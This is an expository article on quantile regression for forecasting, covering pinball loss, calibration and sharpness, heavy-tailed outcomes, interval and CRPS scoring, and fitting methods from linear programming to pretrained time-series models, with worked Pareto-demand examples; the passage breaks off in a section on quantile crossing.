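# Quantile regression for forecasting: pinball loss, heavy-tailed errors and separate tail models

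## Quantile forecasts, prediction intervals and heavy tails

Quantile regression forecasts chosen percentiles of an outcome, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th, from information available in advance. Given the predictors, it estimates the value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability, whereas least-squares regression estimates the mean. The econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It works well in the middle of a distribution, where data are plentiful, but gets harder towards the extremes, where observations are few and, for many outcomes, occasionally enormous. Many forecasters therefore use it only up to some high percentile and fit a separate model to the tail beyond.

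### Quantiles and conditional quantiles

A quantile level τ is a probability between 0 and 1, and the τ-quantile of an outcome Y is the value q for which P(Y ≤ q) = τ. If the distribution has jumps, there may be no such value, and the τ-quantile is then, by convention, the smallest q with P(Y ≤ q) ≥ τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and the 95th percentile is the 0.95-quantile.

If an outcome Y never falls below 1 and exceeds any larger value y with probability y^(-3), it follows a Pareto distribution. Its τ-quantile q satisfies q^(-3) = 1-τ, so q = (1-τ)^(-1/3). The median is 1.26, the 90% quantile 2.15, the 99% quantile 4.64 and the 99.9% quantile 10. If Y is a shop's daily demand for a product in hundreds of units, demand exceeds 215 units on one day in ten and 1,000 units on one day in a thousand.

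A conditional quantile is the τ-quantile of the outcome given the predictors known at the time of the forecast. Suppose half of all days are market days, which the shop can look up on a calendar, and demand doubles on those days. The conditional 90% quantile is then 2.15 on an ordinary day and 4.31 on a market day.

### Why a mean is not enough

The mean of Y is 1.5. A shop that ordered 150 units for every ordinary day would sell out on about 30% of them, since 1.5^(-3) is 0.296. Whether that is too often depends on the costs of shortages and leftovers, which the mean does not reflect. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the shop b in lost profit and each unsold unit costs it h. Stocking one more unit saves b if demand exceeds the current stock q and wastes h otherwise, so the shop should add units as long as b·P(Y > q) is larger than h·P(Y ≤ q), and stop where P(Y ≤ q) = b/(b+h). If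 a lost sale costs nine times as much as a leftover, the right order is the 90% quantile, 215 units. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The pinball loss, which forecasters use to fit and usually to score quantile forecasts, weights the two kinds of error unequally in the same way.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on many series to forecast a new one with little or no further training. Two-thirds of them produce only single values or the parameters of an assumed distribution. A risk manager who wants the probability of losing more than 5% over five days cannot get it from daily point forecasts, however accurate. Daily quantiles are not enough either, because the probability also depends on whether bad days cluster or are offset by good ones. A quantile forecast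 concerns one outcome at a time, so a forecaster who needs the quantile of a weekly total has to forecast the total itself or model how the days depend on each other.

### Intervals from two quantiles

Two quantiles make a prediction interval. The coverage of an interval is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, and the coverage of a single quantile is the share that fall below it. The central interval with nominal coverage 1-δ runs from the δ/2-quantile to the (1-δ/2)-quantile, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, which for the Pareto outcome are 1.02 and 2.71. Prediction intervals are widely used. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) lists national weather centres, which issue them for temperature and rainfall, epidemiologists who contributed to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and entrants to forecasting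 competitions.

Total coverage is a weak check on a central interval because it ignores which side the misses fall on. The interval from 1 to 2.15 also contains the Pareto outcome 90% of the time, and it is shorter than the central interval, 1.15 wide against 1.70. But all its misses lie above its upper end, so demand exceeds that end one time in ten, rather than the one time in twenty expected of a central 90% interval. Allen and colleagues therefore require the outcome to fall below a central interval with probability δ/2 and above it with the same probability.

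### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so outcomes should fall below a calibrated 90% quantile 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast intervals are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster can make intervals arbitrarily sharp by shrinking them, so sharpness is not useful by itself. Calibration alone is also less useful than it may seem.

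Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used a simulation to show that prediction intervals with similar coverage can differ in width. At each of 10,000 steps they drew a number μ from the standard normal distribution, to represent the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so a coverage check cannot separate them. The climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider, however, with an average width of 4.65 compared with 3.29. Gneiting and colleagues recommend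 choosing the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated.

Ignoring relevant information can make a forecast wrong for particular groups of cases, as well as widening its intervals. In the shop example, a forecaster who never looks at the calendar would issue the 90% quantile of all days pooled, which is 3.56. Demand exceeds that figure on 2.2% of ordinary days and 17.8% of market days, which averages to the promised 10%. The shop overstocks on ordinary days, which are half of all days, and runs out on nearly one market day in five. Allen and colleagues distinguish this unconditional calibration, averaged over all cases, from conditional calibration. They define a strong conditional version, auto-calibration, in which the two ends of the interval must be the correct quantiles given the interval that the forecaster issued. The pooled forecast meets even the equivalent of this demanding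 standard for a single quantile, because the forecast never changes and conditioning on it therefore adds no information. To find the fault, one has to group the outcomes by something the forecaster left out, here the market days, or compare the forecast with a sharper one.

Real forecasts show the same trade-off. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals of a standard autoregressive model, which predicts wind speed from its own recent values, covered 90.4% of outcomes with an average width of 6.55 metres per second. A model that also used readings from two nearby weather towers and distinguished between wind regimes covered 88.4%, with an average width of 5.31. Undercoverage probably explains only a small part of the difference in width. If the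 errors were normal, raising coverage from 88.4% to 90.4% would take intervals only about 6% wider, and the autoregressive model's were 23% wider.

### Heavy tails

The normal distribution in these comparisons has a thinner tail than many outcomes do. According to *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), even a sample of a million normal observations is unlikely to include one more than five standard deviations above the mean. The Pareto outcome has a standard deviation of 0.87, so five standard deviations above its mean is 5.83, and about 5,000 observations in a million exceed that value.

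A heavy tail is one whose exceedance probability falls like a power of the outcome. Formally, P(Y > y) = y^(-α)·L(y), where L is a slowly varying function, meaning that L(ty)/L(y) approaches 1 as y grows, for every fixed t > 0. Constants and logarithms are both slowly varying. The exponent α is the tail index, and its inverse, γ = 1/α, is the shape. A heavier tail has a smaller α and a larger γ. The Pareto example has L = 1, α = 3 and γ = 1/3. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) gives the tail index of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom as ν. The Cauchy distribution is the case ν = 1.

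*Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) uses a broader definition, counting as heavy any tail that decays more slowly than every exponential function. This includes the lognormal, whose tail decays more slowly than any exponential but eventually faster than any power. The narrower definition fits the classification in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and rare exceedances. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) classify a tail as heavy when γ > 0 and light when γ = 0, while γ < 0 means that the distribution has a finite upper limit. The lognormal has γ = 0, so it is light-tailed under this classification.

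Doubling the threshold divides the Pareto exceedance probability by 8, whether the step is from 2 to 4 or from 200 to 400. With an exponential tail, doubling the threshold squares the probability, so a chance of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. Making the event ten times rarer always multiplies the Pareto quantile by 10^γ, or 2.15, which is why the quantiles are 2.15, 4.64 and 10.

The tail index α also determines which moments are finite. *Spectral analysis of spatial-sign covariance matrices for heavy-tailed data with dependence* (Chen and Wang, 2025) gives the condition that the moment of order β, the expected value of |Y|^β, is finite when β is below α and infinite when β is above α. For a positive outcome, this moment is the integral of β·y^(β-1)·P(Y > y). With a power-law tail, the integrand behaves like y^(β-1-α) for large y, so the integral converges only if β is less than α. The mean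 is therefore finite if α is above 1, and the variance is finite if α is above 2. At exactly 1 or 2, the result depends on the function L, and with a pure power law the moment is infinite. The Pareto outcome has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, but its third moment is infinite, so it has no skewness. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, but its quantiles exist at every level, so a forecaster can still issue a median and a 90% interval.

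### How little the centre reveals

Distributions that look alike over most of their range can have very different extremes. The quantiles in the first three rows below come from the textbook table *Critical Values for the t Distribution*, and those in the last row come from the formula (1-τ)^(-1/3).

| Distribution | Tail index α | 80% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | 99.9% divided by 90% |
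|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none (γ = 0) | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 2.4 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 4.54 | 10.21 | 6.2 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 1.38 | 3.08 | 31.82 | 318.31 | 103 |
| Pareto example | 3 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 10.00 | 4.6 |

From the 80% to the 90% level, the quantile of the normal distribution grows by a factor of 1.52 and that of the t distribution by 1.67, a difference that would be hard to detect in a modest sample. From the 90% to the 99.9% level, the factors are 2.4 and 6.2. If a forecaster matched a normal distribution to the t outcome at its 90% quantile, the forecast 99.9% quantile would be 3.9, while the true value is 10.2. Outcomes would exceed the forecast about 14 times in a thousand instead of once.

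Knowing that the tail is a power law is of limited help. The t distribution and the Pareto example both have tail index 3, but their ratios in the last column differ because the t distribution settles into its power law slowly. Far enough into the tail, each tenfold drop in exceedance probability should multiply the t distribution's quantile by 2.15. The actual factor is 2.77 from 90% to 99%, 2.25 from 99% to 99.9% and 2.17 from 99.9% to 99.99%. Estimating the tail index from the first of those steps would give about 2.3 instead of 3, and every quantile further out would be overstated. The plentiful data near the centre are therefore misleading about the tail, and the relevant data are scarce. A thousand days of sales contain, on average, one day above the 99.9% quantile.

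For this reason, Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn against extrapolating a model trained on quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 to the 1st or 99th percentile. More generally, Engelke and colleagues note that any statistical guarantee where there are no data requires an additional assumption. Extreme value theory offers a fairly mild one, that outcomes above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has only a scale and a shape to estimate.

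## The pinball loss and what it rewards

The pinball loss compares a forecast quantile q with the outcome y. At quantile level τ, the loss is τ(y-q) when y is above q and (1-τ)(q-y) when y is at or below q. Lower is better, and a forecast that equals the outcome has a loss of zero.

Suppose the shop forecasts 215 units as the 90% quantile of tomorrow's demand. If customers want 300 units, the forecast is 85 units too low and the loss is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. If they want 150, the forecast is 65 units too high and the loss is 0.1 × 65 = 6.5. Each unit of underforecast adds nine times as much to the loss as a unit of overforecast. At τ = 0.5, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

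### Why the τ-quantile has the smallest expected loss

If the forecast q rises slightly, the loss on each outcome above q falls by τ per unit, and the loss on each outcome at or below q rises by 1-τ per unit. With F(q) = P(Y ≤ q), the slope of the expected loss is therefore (1-τ)F(q) - τ(1-F(q)) = F(q) - τ. This is negative when F(q) < τ and positive when F(q) > τ, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the τ-quantile and rises after it. If F jumps past τ at a single value, the slope changes sign there, and that value is the minimizer. If F equals τ over an interval, every point in the interval is a τ-quantile and has the same expected loss.

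For the Pareto outcome, demand exceeds q by q^(-2)/2 on average (the integral of y^(-3) from q upwards), counting days with no excess as zero. Including overforecasts, the expected loss is q^(-2)/2 + (1-τ)(q - 1.5) for any q of at least 1. At τ = 0.9 this is 0.173 at the true quantile, 2.15. A forecast of 1.15, which is 100 units too low, has an expected loss of 0.341, and a forecast of 3.15, which is 100 units too high, has 0.216. The low forecast increases the loss about four times as much as the high one. Above the quantile, the slope of the expected loss, F(q) - 0.9, can never exceed 0.1, so forecasting too high adds relatively little loss at this level.

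### The loss as a cost

*The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) defines the newsvendor cost as b per unit short plus h per unit left over. This cost is exactly b+h times the pinball loss at level b/(b+h), so the same order minimizes both. With b = 9 and h = 1, an order of 215 units has an expected loss of 17.3 units and an expected cost of 173 a day, compared with an expected cost of 222 a day for ordering the mean, 150 units.

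Demand usually comes in whole units, so *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) looks for the smallest order at which one more unit would no longer reduce the expected cost. That is the smallest whole number Q with F(Q) ≥ b/(b+h), the usual convention for quantiles of distributions with jumps. A public health agency may instead pay C for each unit of a resource, needed or not, and lose L for each unit of need it cannot meet. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) gives the matching quantile level as 1 - C/L, so a resource that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents again calls for the 90% quantile.

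The calculation assumes that the shop learns what demand was, but a shop that sells out knows only its sales. If it has never stocked more than 200 units and demand exceeds 200 on one day in eight, it can tell from its records that the 90% quantile is above 200, but not how far above. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) replaces the pinball loss with one that needs only sales and stock levels, and proves that under certain assumptions the same order quantity minimizes the expected value of both losses.

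### Consistency and elicitability

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) simulates what happens when the loss does not match the quantity that forecasters report. The outcome was a volatile asset value, the square of a normal variable whose variance changed from day to day. A "statistician" knew each day's variance and forecast the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. When each absolute error was divided by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average of the three. The statistician forecast the mean correctly, but mean absolute error is smallest for the median, which here is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who knew the variance and reported the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

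A loss is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as the mean or a quantile, if reporting the true value of that feature always gives the smallest expected loss. It is strictly consistent if no other report does equally well. A feature is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent loss. The slope calculation above proves that the pinball loss is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile when the outcome has a finite mean, so quantiles are elicitable.

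Some familiar features of a distribution are not elicitable. A feature is elicitable only if, whenever two distributions share a value of it, every mixture of them has that value too. Quantiles meet this condition because if P(Y ≤ q) is 0.9 under both distributions, it is 0.9 under any mixture of them. The variance fails it because an outcome that is certainly 0 and an outcome that is certainly 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of them has variance 0.25. Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the outcomes beyond a given quantile, is not elicitable either.

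Quantiles are easy to score partly because they depend on little of the distribution. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, points out that changing a distribution anywhere except at the quantile does not move the quantile, but changing the tail generally moves the mean. Two forecasters who both put the 90% quantile at 2.15 have the same loss on every outcome, even if one thinks demand above 300 units is impossible and the other expects it regularly.

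Within those limits, the loss rewards both calibration and the use of relevant information. The pooled 90% quantile of 3.56 ignores the shop's calendar. It passes a coverage check, but its expected pinball loss is 0.309, compared with 0.260 for forecasting the correct quantile for each kind of day.

A forecast that uses more information can have a lower pinball loss even if it is less well calibrated. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on S&P index futures from 2008 to 2022. A model that used intraday prices had an average loss of 4.02, compared with 5.11 for "historical simulation", which takes the 1% quantile of the last 250 trading days. Yet a calibration test rejected only the intraday model. Dimitriadis and Puke split each average loss into a miscalibration term, minus a term for how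 well the forecasts separate risky days from quiet ones, plus a constant of 5.58 that is the same for all forecasters. Miscalibration added 0.27 to the intraday model's loss and 0.08 to that of historical simulation, but separating risky days from quiet ones reduced the losses by 1.83 and 0.54, respectively. Banking regulators rely on calibration tests, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that such tests could disqualify the better forecasts.

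### Other losses for the same quantile

The pinball loss is one of many consistent losses for a quantile. Applying any increasing function g to both the forecast and the outcome before computing the pinball loss gives another. The slope of the expected loss at forecast q is then g'(q)(F(q) - τ), which still changes sign at the τ-quantile. Gneiting calls these losses generalized piecewise linear and, drawing on earlier results by Thomson and Saerens, states that under mild smoothness conditions a loss is consistent for the τ-quantile if and only if it belongs to this class.

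The "only if" half can be explained with a two-value distribution. For a forecast q, consider an outcome that takes one value below q with probability τ and one value above q with probability 1-τ. Since q is a τ-quantile, the expected loss, as a function of the forecast, must be flat at q. So τ times the slope of the loss at the lower value must cancel 1-τ times its slope at the upper value. This holds for every such pair of values, so the slope must be the same for all outcomes below q and the same for all outcomes above it, in the ratio 1-τ to -τ. The only remaining choice is a common factor that depends on q, which is g'(q).

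Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, interpret the choice of g through bets. Suppose a stake of 1 returns 10 if demand exceeds some threshold θ. The bet is worth taking if P(Y > θ) is more than 0.1, that is, if the 90% quantile is above θ. A bettor who relies on the forecast q takes every bet with a threshold below q. The bettor's regret is 1 for each bet taken where demand stays at or below θ, and 9 for each bet declined where demand exceeds θ. Summing these regrets over all thresholds with equal weight gives ten times the pinball loss. Other members of the class weight each threshold θ by g'(θ).

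The weights can change which of two imperfect forecasts has the lower expected loss. Suppose two forecasts of the 90% quantile of the Pareto outcome are 1.6 and 3.1. Their expected pinball losses are 0.205 and 0.212, so 1.6 is better. With g equal to the logarithm, which gives high thresholds less weight, the expected losses are 0.095 and 0.091, so 3.1 is better. Both expected losses are still smallest at the true quantile, 2.15. The ranking can change because one forecast is too low and the other too high. If both were too low, the one nearer the true quantile would be at least as good under every consistent loss, a property that Ehm and colleagues call order sensitivity. Similarly, if two forecasters both use their information perfectly and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one has an expected loss at least as low for every choice of g.

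When a forecast serves a single decision with known costs, those costs determine the loss. National weather services have no such guide because their forecasts serve many users. For these cases, Ehm and colleagues propose plotting average regret against θ in what they call a Murphy diagram. A forecast whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every consistent loss. Ehm and colleagues used the diagram to compare 90% quantile forecasts from the two wind-speed models at Stateline. Outcomes fell below the regime-switching model's quantiles 89.7% of the time and below the autoregressive model's 90.9% of the time. But the regime-switching quantiles were lower on average, at 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, and they also performed better in the diagram.

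### Outcomes with an infinite mean

The pinball loss grows linearly with the outcome when the outcome is above the forecast, so its expected value is finite only if the outcome has a finite mean. If the outcome has a Cauchy distribution, or a power-law tail with tail index below 1, every forecast has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to compare forecasts.

The expected difference between two forecasts' losses on the same outcome is finite for any distribution, even when each expected loss is infinite. If y lies above both q1 and q2, the losses are τ(y - q1) and τ(y - q2), and subtracting one from the other removes y. Wherever y falls, the difference is at most the distance between the two forecasts. Its expected value is the signed area between F and the constant τ from one forecast to the other, and the τ-quantile still minimises the expected loss relative to any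 fixed forecast. For example, the 90% quantile of the standard Cauchy distribution is 3.08. A forecaster who issues the normal distribution's 1.28 instead has an average loss 0.077 higher per outcome, although both expected losses are infinite.

Statisticians use this by subtracting the loss of a fixed forecast, usually zero, from every loss. According to *Universal Consistency and Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2017), Huber introduced such shifted losses in 1967. The same shift helps squared error less, because it only lowers the requirement from a finite variance to a finite mean, which squared error still needs because it estimates the mean. Another option is to choose a different g, since Gneiting's condition for strict consistency requires only that g(Y) have a finite mean. For example, if a positive outcome has a power-law upper tail and no comparable concentration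 near zero, its logarithm has a finite mean however small the tail index.

Köhler (2023), in *On the Connection between Lp- and Risk Consistency*, studied forecasting rules whose expected loss approaches the minimum as data accumulate. If the outcome has a finite mean and the conditional quantiles are unique, such rules also approach the true conditional quantile in mean absolute distance. With the shifted loss and an infinite mean, they may not. This can happen when, in rare cases, outcomes are so spread out that moving the forecast a long way barely changes the probability of exceeding it. A large error in those cases adds almost nothing to the expected loss but much to the average distance.

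### Scoring intervals and whole distributions

Forecasters usually score a central interval from l to u, with nominal coverage 1-δ, by the interval score. This is the width u - l plus, if the outcome y falls outside the interval, a penalty of 2/δ times its distance from the nearer endpoint. As Allen and colleagues note, the score equals 2/δ times the sum of two pinball losses, one for l at level δ/2 and one for u at level 1-δ/2. When y is inside the interval, the two losses are (δ/2)(y - l) and (δ/2)(u - y), which add up to δ/2 times the width. When y is above u, the sum is δ/2 times the width plus y - u, and multiplying by 2/δ gives the width plus the penalty.

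For the Pareto outcome, the central 90% interval runs from 1.02 to 2.71. When demand is 3 (300 units), its score is the width, 1.70, plus 20 times the miss of 0.29, or 7.4. The score is consistent for the central interval because it has one part for each endpoint, and each part is consistent for that endpoint's quantile. The shorter 90% interval from 1 to 2.15 has a worse expected score, 3.31 compared with 3.06 for the central interval, because its upper end is below the 95% quantile.

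Integrating the pinball loss over all quantile levels τ from 0 to 1 scores the whole forecast distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that twice this integral equals the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is more commonly defined as the integral over all x of (G(x) - 1{y ≤ x})², where G is the forecast distribution function, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. To see why the two definitions agree, take a value x above y. The forecast quantiles beyond x are those at levels τ above G(x), and each adds a loss of 1-τ per unit of distance at x. Twice the integral of 1-τ from G(x) to 1 is (1 - G(x))². Values of x below y contribute G(x)² in the same way.

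The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises its expected value by issuing the distribution they believe in. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it for forecast distributions with a finite mean and gives the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast as the integral of F(x)(1 - F(x)). This integral is 0.3 for the Pareto outcome.

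### How little the far tail counts

The expected CRPS of 0.3 can be split by quantile level. With s = 1-τ, the true quantile is s^(-1/3). Substituting this into the expected loss gives 1.5(s^(2/3) - s), which shrinks towards zero as the level approaches 1. Its integral over all levels is 0.15, half the expected CRPS. Levels above 0.99 contribute 0.00034, or 0.23% of that integral. The table gives the same calculation for two other distributions, again assuming a perfect forecast.

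| Share of expected CRPS from levels above | Normal | Pareto example (γ = 1/3) | Pareto with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.23% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.0006% | 0.0055% | 0.11% |

The top 1% of quantile levels contributes a larger share of the score when the tail is heavier, but that share is still only 1.4% at γ = 0.9, where the variance is infinite and the mean is barely finite.

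A forecaster therefore has little to gain from getting the tail right. Suppose a forecaster issues the correct Pareto distribution up to the 99% quantile, 464 units, and gives larger demand no probability. Demand exceeds that limit on one day in a hundred, sometimes by a wide margin, yet the expected CRPS rises by only 0.00009, or 0.03%. Setting every quantile of the correct distribution 0.7% too high would raise it about as much. Because the average losses contain sampling noise, no realistic number of days would be enough to detect the missing tail.

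Bracher and colleagues found this leniency in real forecasts. They rescored 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two were accurate in the centre but had tails that were too light. They did comparatively well on the CRPS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the observed value.

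Weighting the levels equally is a convention. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses the weighted interval score, which averages twice the pinball loss over 23 levels from 0.01 to 0.99. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* notes that the score's designers chose the usual weights to approximate the CRPS, not for reasons related to public health decisions. The 23 levels are slightly denser near the ends, so the 99% quantile would supply 1.7% of the expected score for the Pareto outcome, and higher quantiles would supply none. The score stays proper under any other non-negative weights, so a forecaster who needs the tail can give the high levels more weight, although the average loss at those levels depends on very few exceedances.

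## Fitting conditional quantiles and building intervals from them

A forecaster usually has past outcomes but does not know their distribution. The forecast with the smallest total pinball loss on those outcomes estimates the quantile. Without predictors, this estimate is the ordinary sample quantile. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended the same minimisation to forecasts that depend linearly on predictors.

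In linear quantile regression, the conditional τ-quantile is a constant plus a coefficient times each predictor. Fitting minimises the total pinball loss at level τ, so each level has its own coefficients. Median regression is much older than regression at other levels. According to *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017), Boscovich fitted a line in the 18th century by minimising the sum of absolute residuals, with the restriction that the residuals average zero, and Edgeworth dropped that restriction in 1888. Koenker knows of nobody who considered regression at other levels before he and Bassett began work in the mid-1970s.

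If the only predictor is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether it is a market day, the shop's fitted 90% quantiles would be the sample 90% quantile of past ordinary days and that of past market days. If a predictor has many values, there are few past days at each one, and the linear model lets the forecaster pool days across values.

### The linear programme

Let y_i be the i-th of n outcomes, x_i its predictors (including a constant 1) and b the p coefficients. Each residual is the difference between two nonnegative amounts, u_i above the fitted plane and v_i below it. The fit minimises the sum of τu_i + (1-τ)v_i over all observations, subject to y_i = x_i·b + u_i - v_i for each i. At the minimum, u_i and v_i are never both positive, because lowering both by the same amount would reduce the loss and still satisfy the constraint.

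The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear programme with its minimum at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At least p residuals are zero at a corner, so a fitted plane with p coefficients passes through at least p observations. A line with an intercept and a slope, for example, passes through at least two. The fit can pass through more if the data happen to line up. Koenker notes in *Quantile Regression in R* that eight of the 21 measurements in an often-analysed industrial dataset lie exactly on one plane with four coefficients.

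Shifting the fitted plane up or down shows how close the share of observations below it is to τ. Suppose N of the n observations lie strictly below the plane and Z lie on it. Raising the intercept slightly increases the loss by 1-τ per unit for each of the N + Z observations at or below the plane and reduces it by τ per unit for each of the others, a net change of N + Z - nτ. Lowering it slightly changes the loss by nτ - N per unit. Neither change can be negative at the minimum, so N ≤ nτ ≤ N + Z. With Z = p, the share below the plane is within p/n of τ.

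### Five days by hand

Suppose the shop knows how many coach parties will visit the town each day. On five past days with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 parties, demand was 1, 3, 2, 6 and 4, in hundreds of units. The best line passes through two of the five points, so we only need to compare the ten lines that join pairs of points.

| Line through the days with | Fitted demand for x parties | Total loss at τ = 0.5 | Total loss at τ = 0.75 |
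|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 parties | 1 + 2x | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 + 0.5x | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 + 1.67x | 3.17 | 1.75 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 + 0.75x | **2.25** | 3.13 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 - x | 6.00 | 7.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.5 + 1.5x | 3.25 | **1.63** |
| 1 and 4 | 2.67 + 0.33x | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| 2 and 3 | -6 + 4x | 9.00 | 10.50 |
| 2 and 4 | x | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 12 - 2x | 12.00 | 6.00 |

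The fitted median is 1 + 0.75x and the fitted 75% quantile is 1.5 + 1.5x. Three days lie below the 75% line and two lie on it. This agrees with the count above, since nτ = 3.75 is between 3 and 5.

The median line would not change if demand on the day with three parties had been 60 instead of 6, because that day is already above the line and only its side matters. The least-squares slope would rise from 0.9 to 6.3. The 75% line would also move up, because it passes through that day.

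The line 1.5 + 1.5x also has the smallest loss at every level above 0.6, so the fitted 75%, 95% and 99.9% quantiles are all the same line. Five days contain too little information to separate them, and larger samples have the same problem at more extreme levels.

Koenker's software guide has a fuller example, which uses the food spending and income of 235 working-class Belgian households in the 19th century. For each extra franc of income, the fitted 5% quantile of food spending rises by 0.34 francs, the median by 0.56 and the 95% quantile by 0.71, so spending varies more among richer households. Two households that spent unusually little on food pull the least-squares line enough to put its intercept above that of every quantile line Koenker plotted.

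For a few thousand observations or fewer, Koenker's software uses the simplex method, which lowers the loss by moving from corner to corner of the allowed region. For larger problems he recommends interior-point methods, which approach the solution from inside the region. The software can also find the solutions for all quantile levels at once.

### Replacing the linear model

Additive models replace each predictor's straight line with a smooth curve and sum the curves. If each curve is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, the forecast is still linear in the weights and the fit remains a linear programme. It also remains one after adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, or of changes in a curve's slope, to keep the curves from fitting noise. Koenker reports efficient fits with several thousand parameters.

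Quantile forests grow many decision trees, each of which sorts past days into groups with similar predictors. For a new day, the forest gives more weight to the past days that fall into the same groups. The forecast is a quantile of the weighted past outcomes, so it can never exceed the largest outcome in the training data, which is a serious restriction in a heavy tail. Quantile forests do not minimise the pinball loss directly.

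Gradient boosting builds the forecast from small trees, each of which corrects the sum of the earlier ones. Each new tree is fitted to the negative gradient of the loss, which for the pinball loss is τ for each outcome above the current forecast and τ-1 for each outcome below it. An outcome far above the forecast therefore has no more influence on how the tree groups the days than one just above it.

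Gradient descent can train a neural network to minimise the pinball loss. A single network can predict quantiles at several levels at once, with one output for each level, by minimising the sum of the pinball losses across levels. The levels then share most of the network's parameters.

Many recent pretrained time-series models belong to this last group. Only a minority of the models in the 2025 survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues did, but *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models now output quantiles at fixed levels. Two examples are Chronos-2, from Amazon, and TiRex-2, the successor to TiRex. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, *t0* lists an approximate CRPS of 0.485 for Chronos-2, 0.489 for TiRex and 0.478 for TiRex-2, on a scale where a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier scores 1. The benchmark approximates the CRPS with the nine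 quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so these scores do not measure accuracy in the far tail.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 120 million parameters that forecasts up to 1,024 future steps at once. For each step it outputs 21 quantiles, at levels 0.01, 0.99 and every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, and the training loss is the sum of their pinball losses. Before computing the loss, Ansari and colleagues subtract the series' historical mean, divide by its standard deviation and apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear close to zero and grows like a logarithm for large values. An outcome 10 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0, and one 100 standard deviations above it becomes 5.3.

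Pinball loss on the transformed outcome is one of the consistent losses that Gneiting described, so the training target is still the τ-quantile, and inverting the transformation gives the quantile on the original scale. Very large outcomes contribute much less to the loss than they would without the transformation, and the expected loss is finite even for an outcome with an infinite mean.

Chronos-2 predicts quantiles at 21 levels and interpolates linearly between them. This is inaccurate in a heavy tail wherever the levels are far apart. For the Pareto outcome, the 95% and 99% quantiles are 2.71 and 4.64, so linear interpolation gives 3.92 for the 97.5% quantile, while the true value is 3.42. Demand exceeds 3.92 only 1.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. Interpolation cannot give quantiles above the 99% level, which is the highest of the 21.

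### Quantile crossing

Fitted lines for different levels usually have different slopes, so they cross somewhere. The 5% and 95% lines for the Belgian households meet at an income of about 170 francs, a sixth of the sample average. Below that income, the fitted 5% quantile is higher than the fitted 95% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles.

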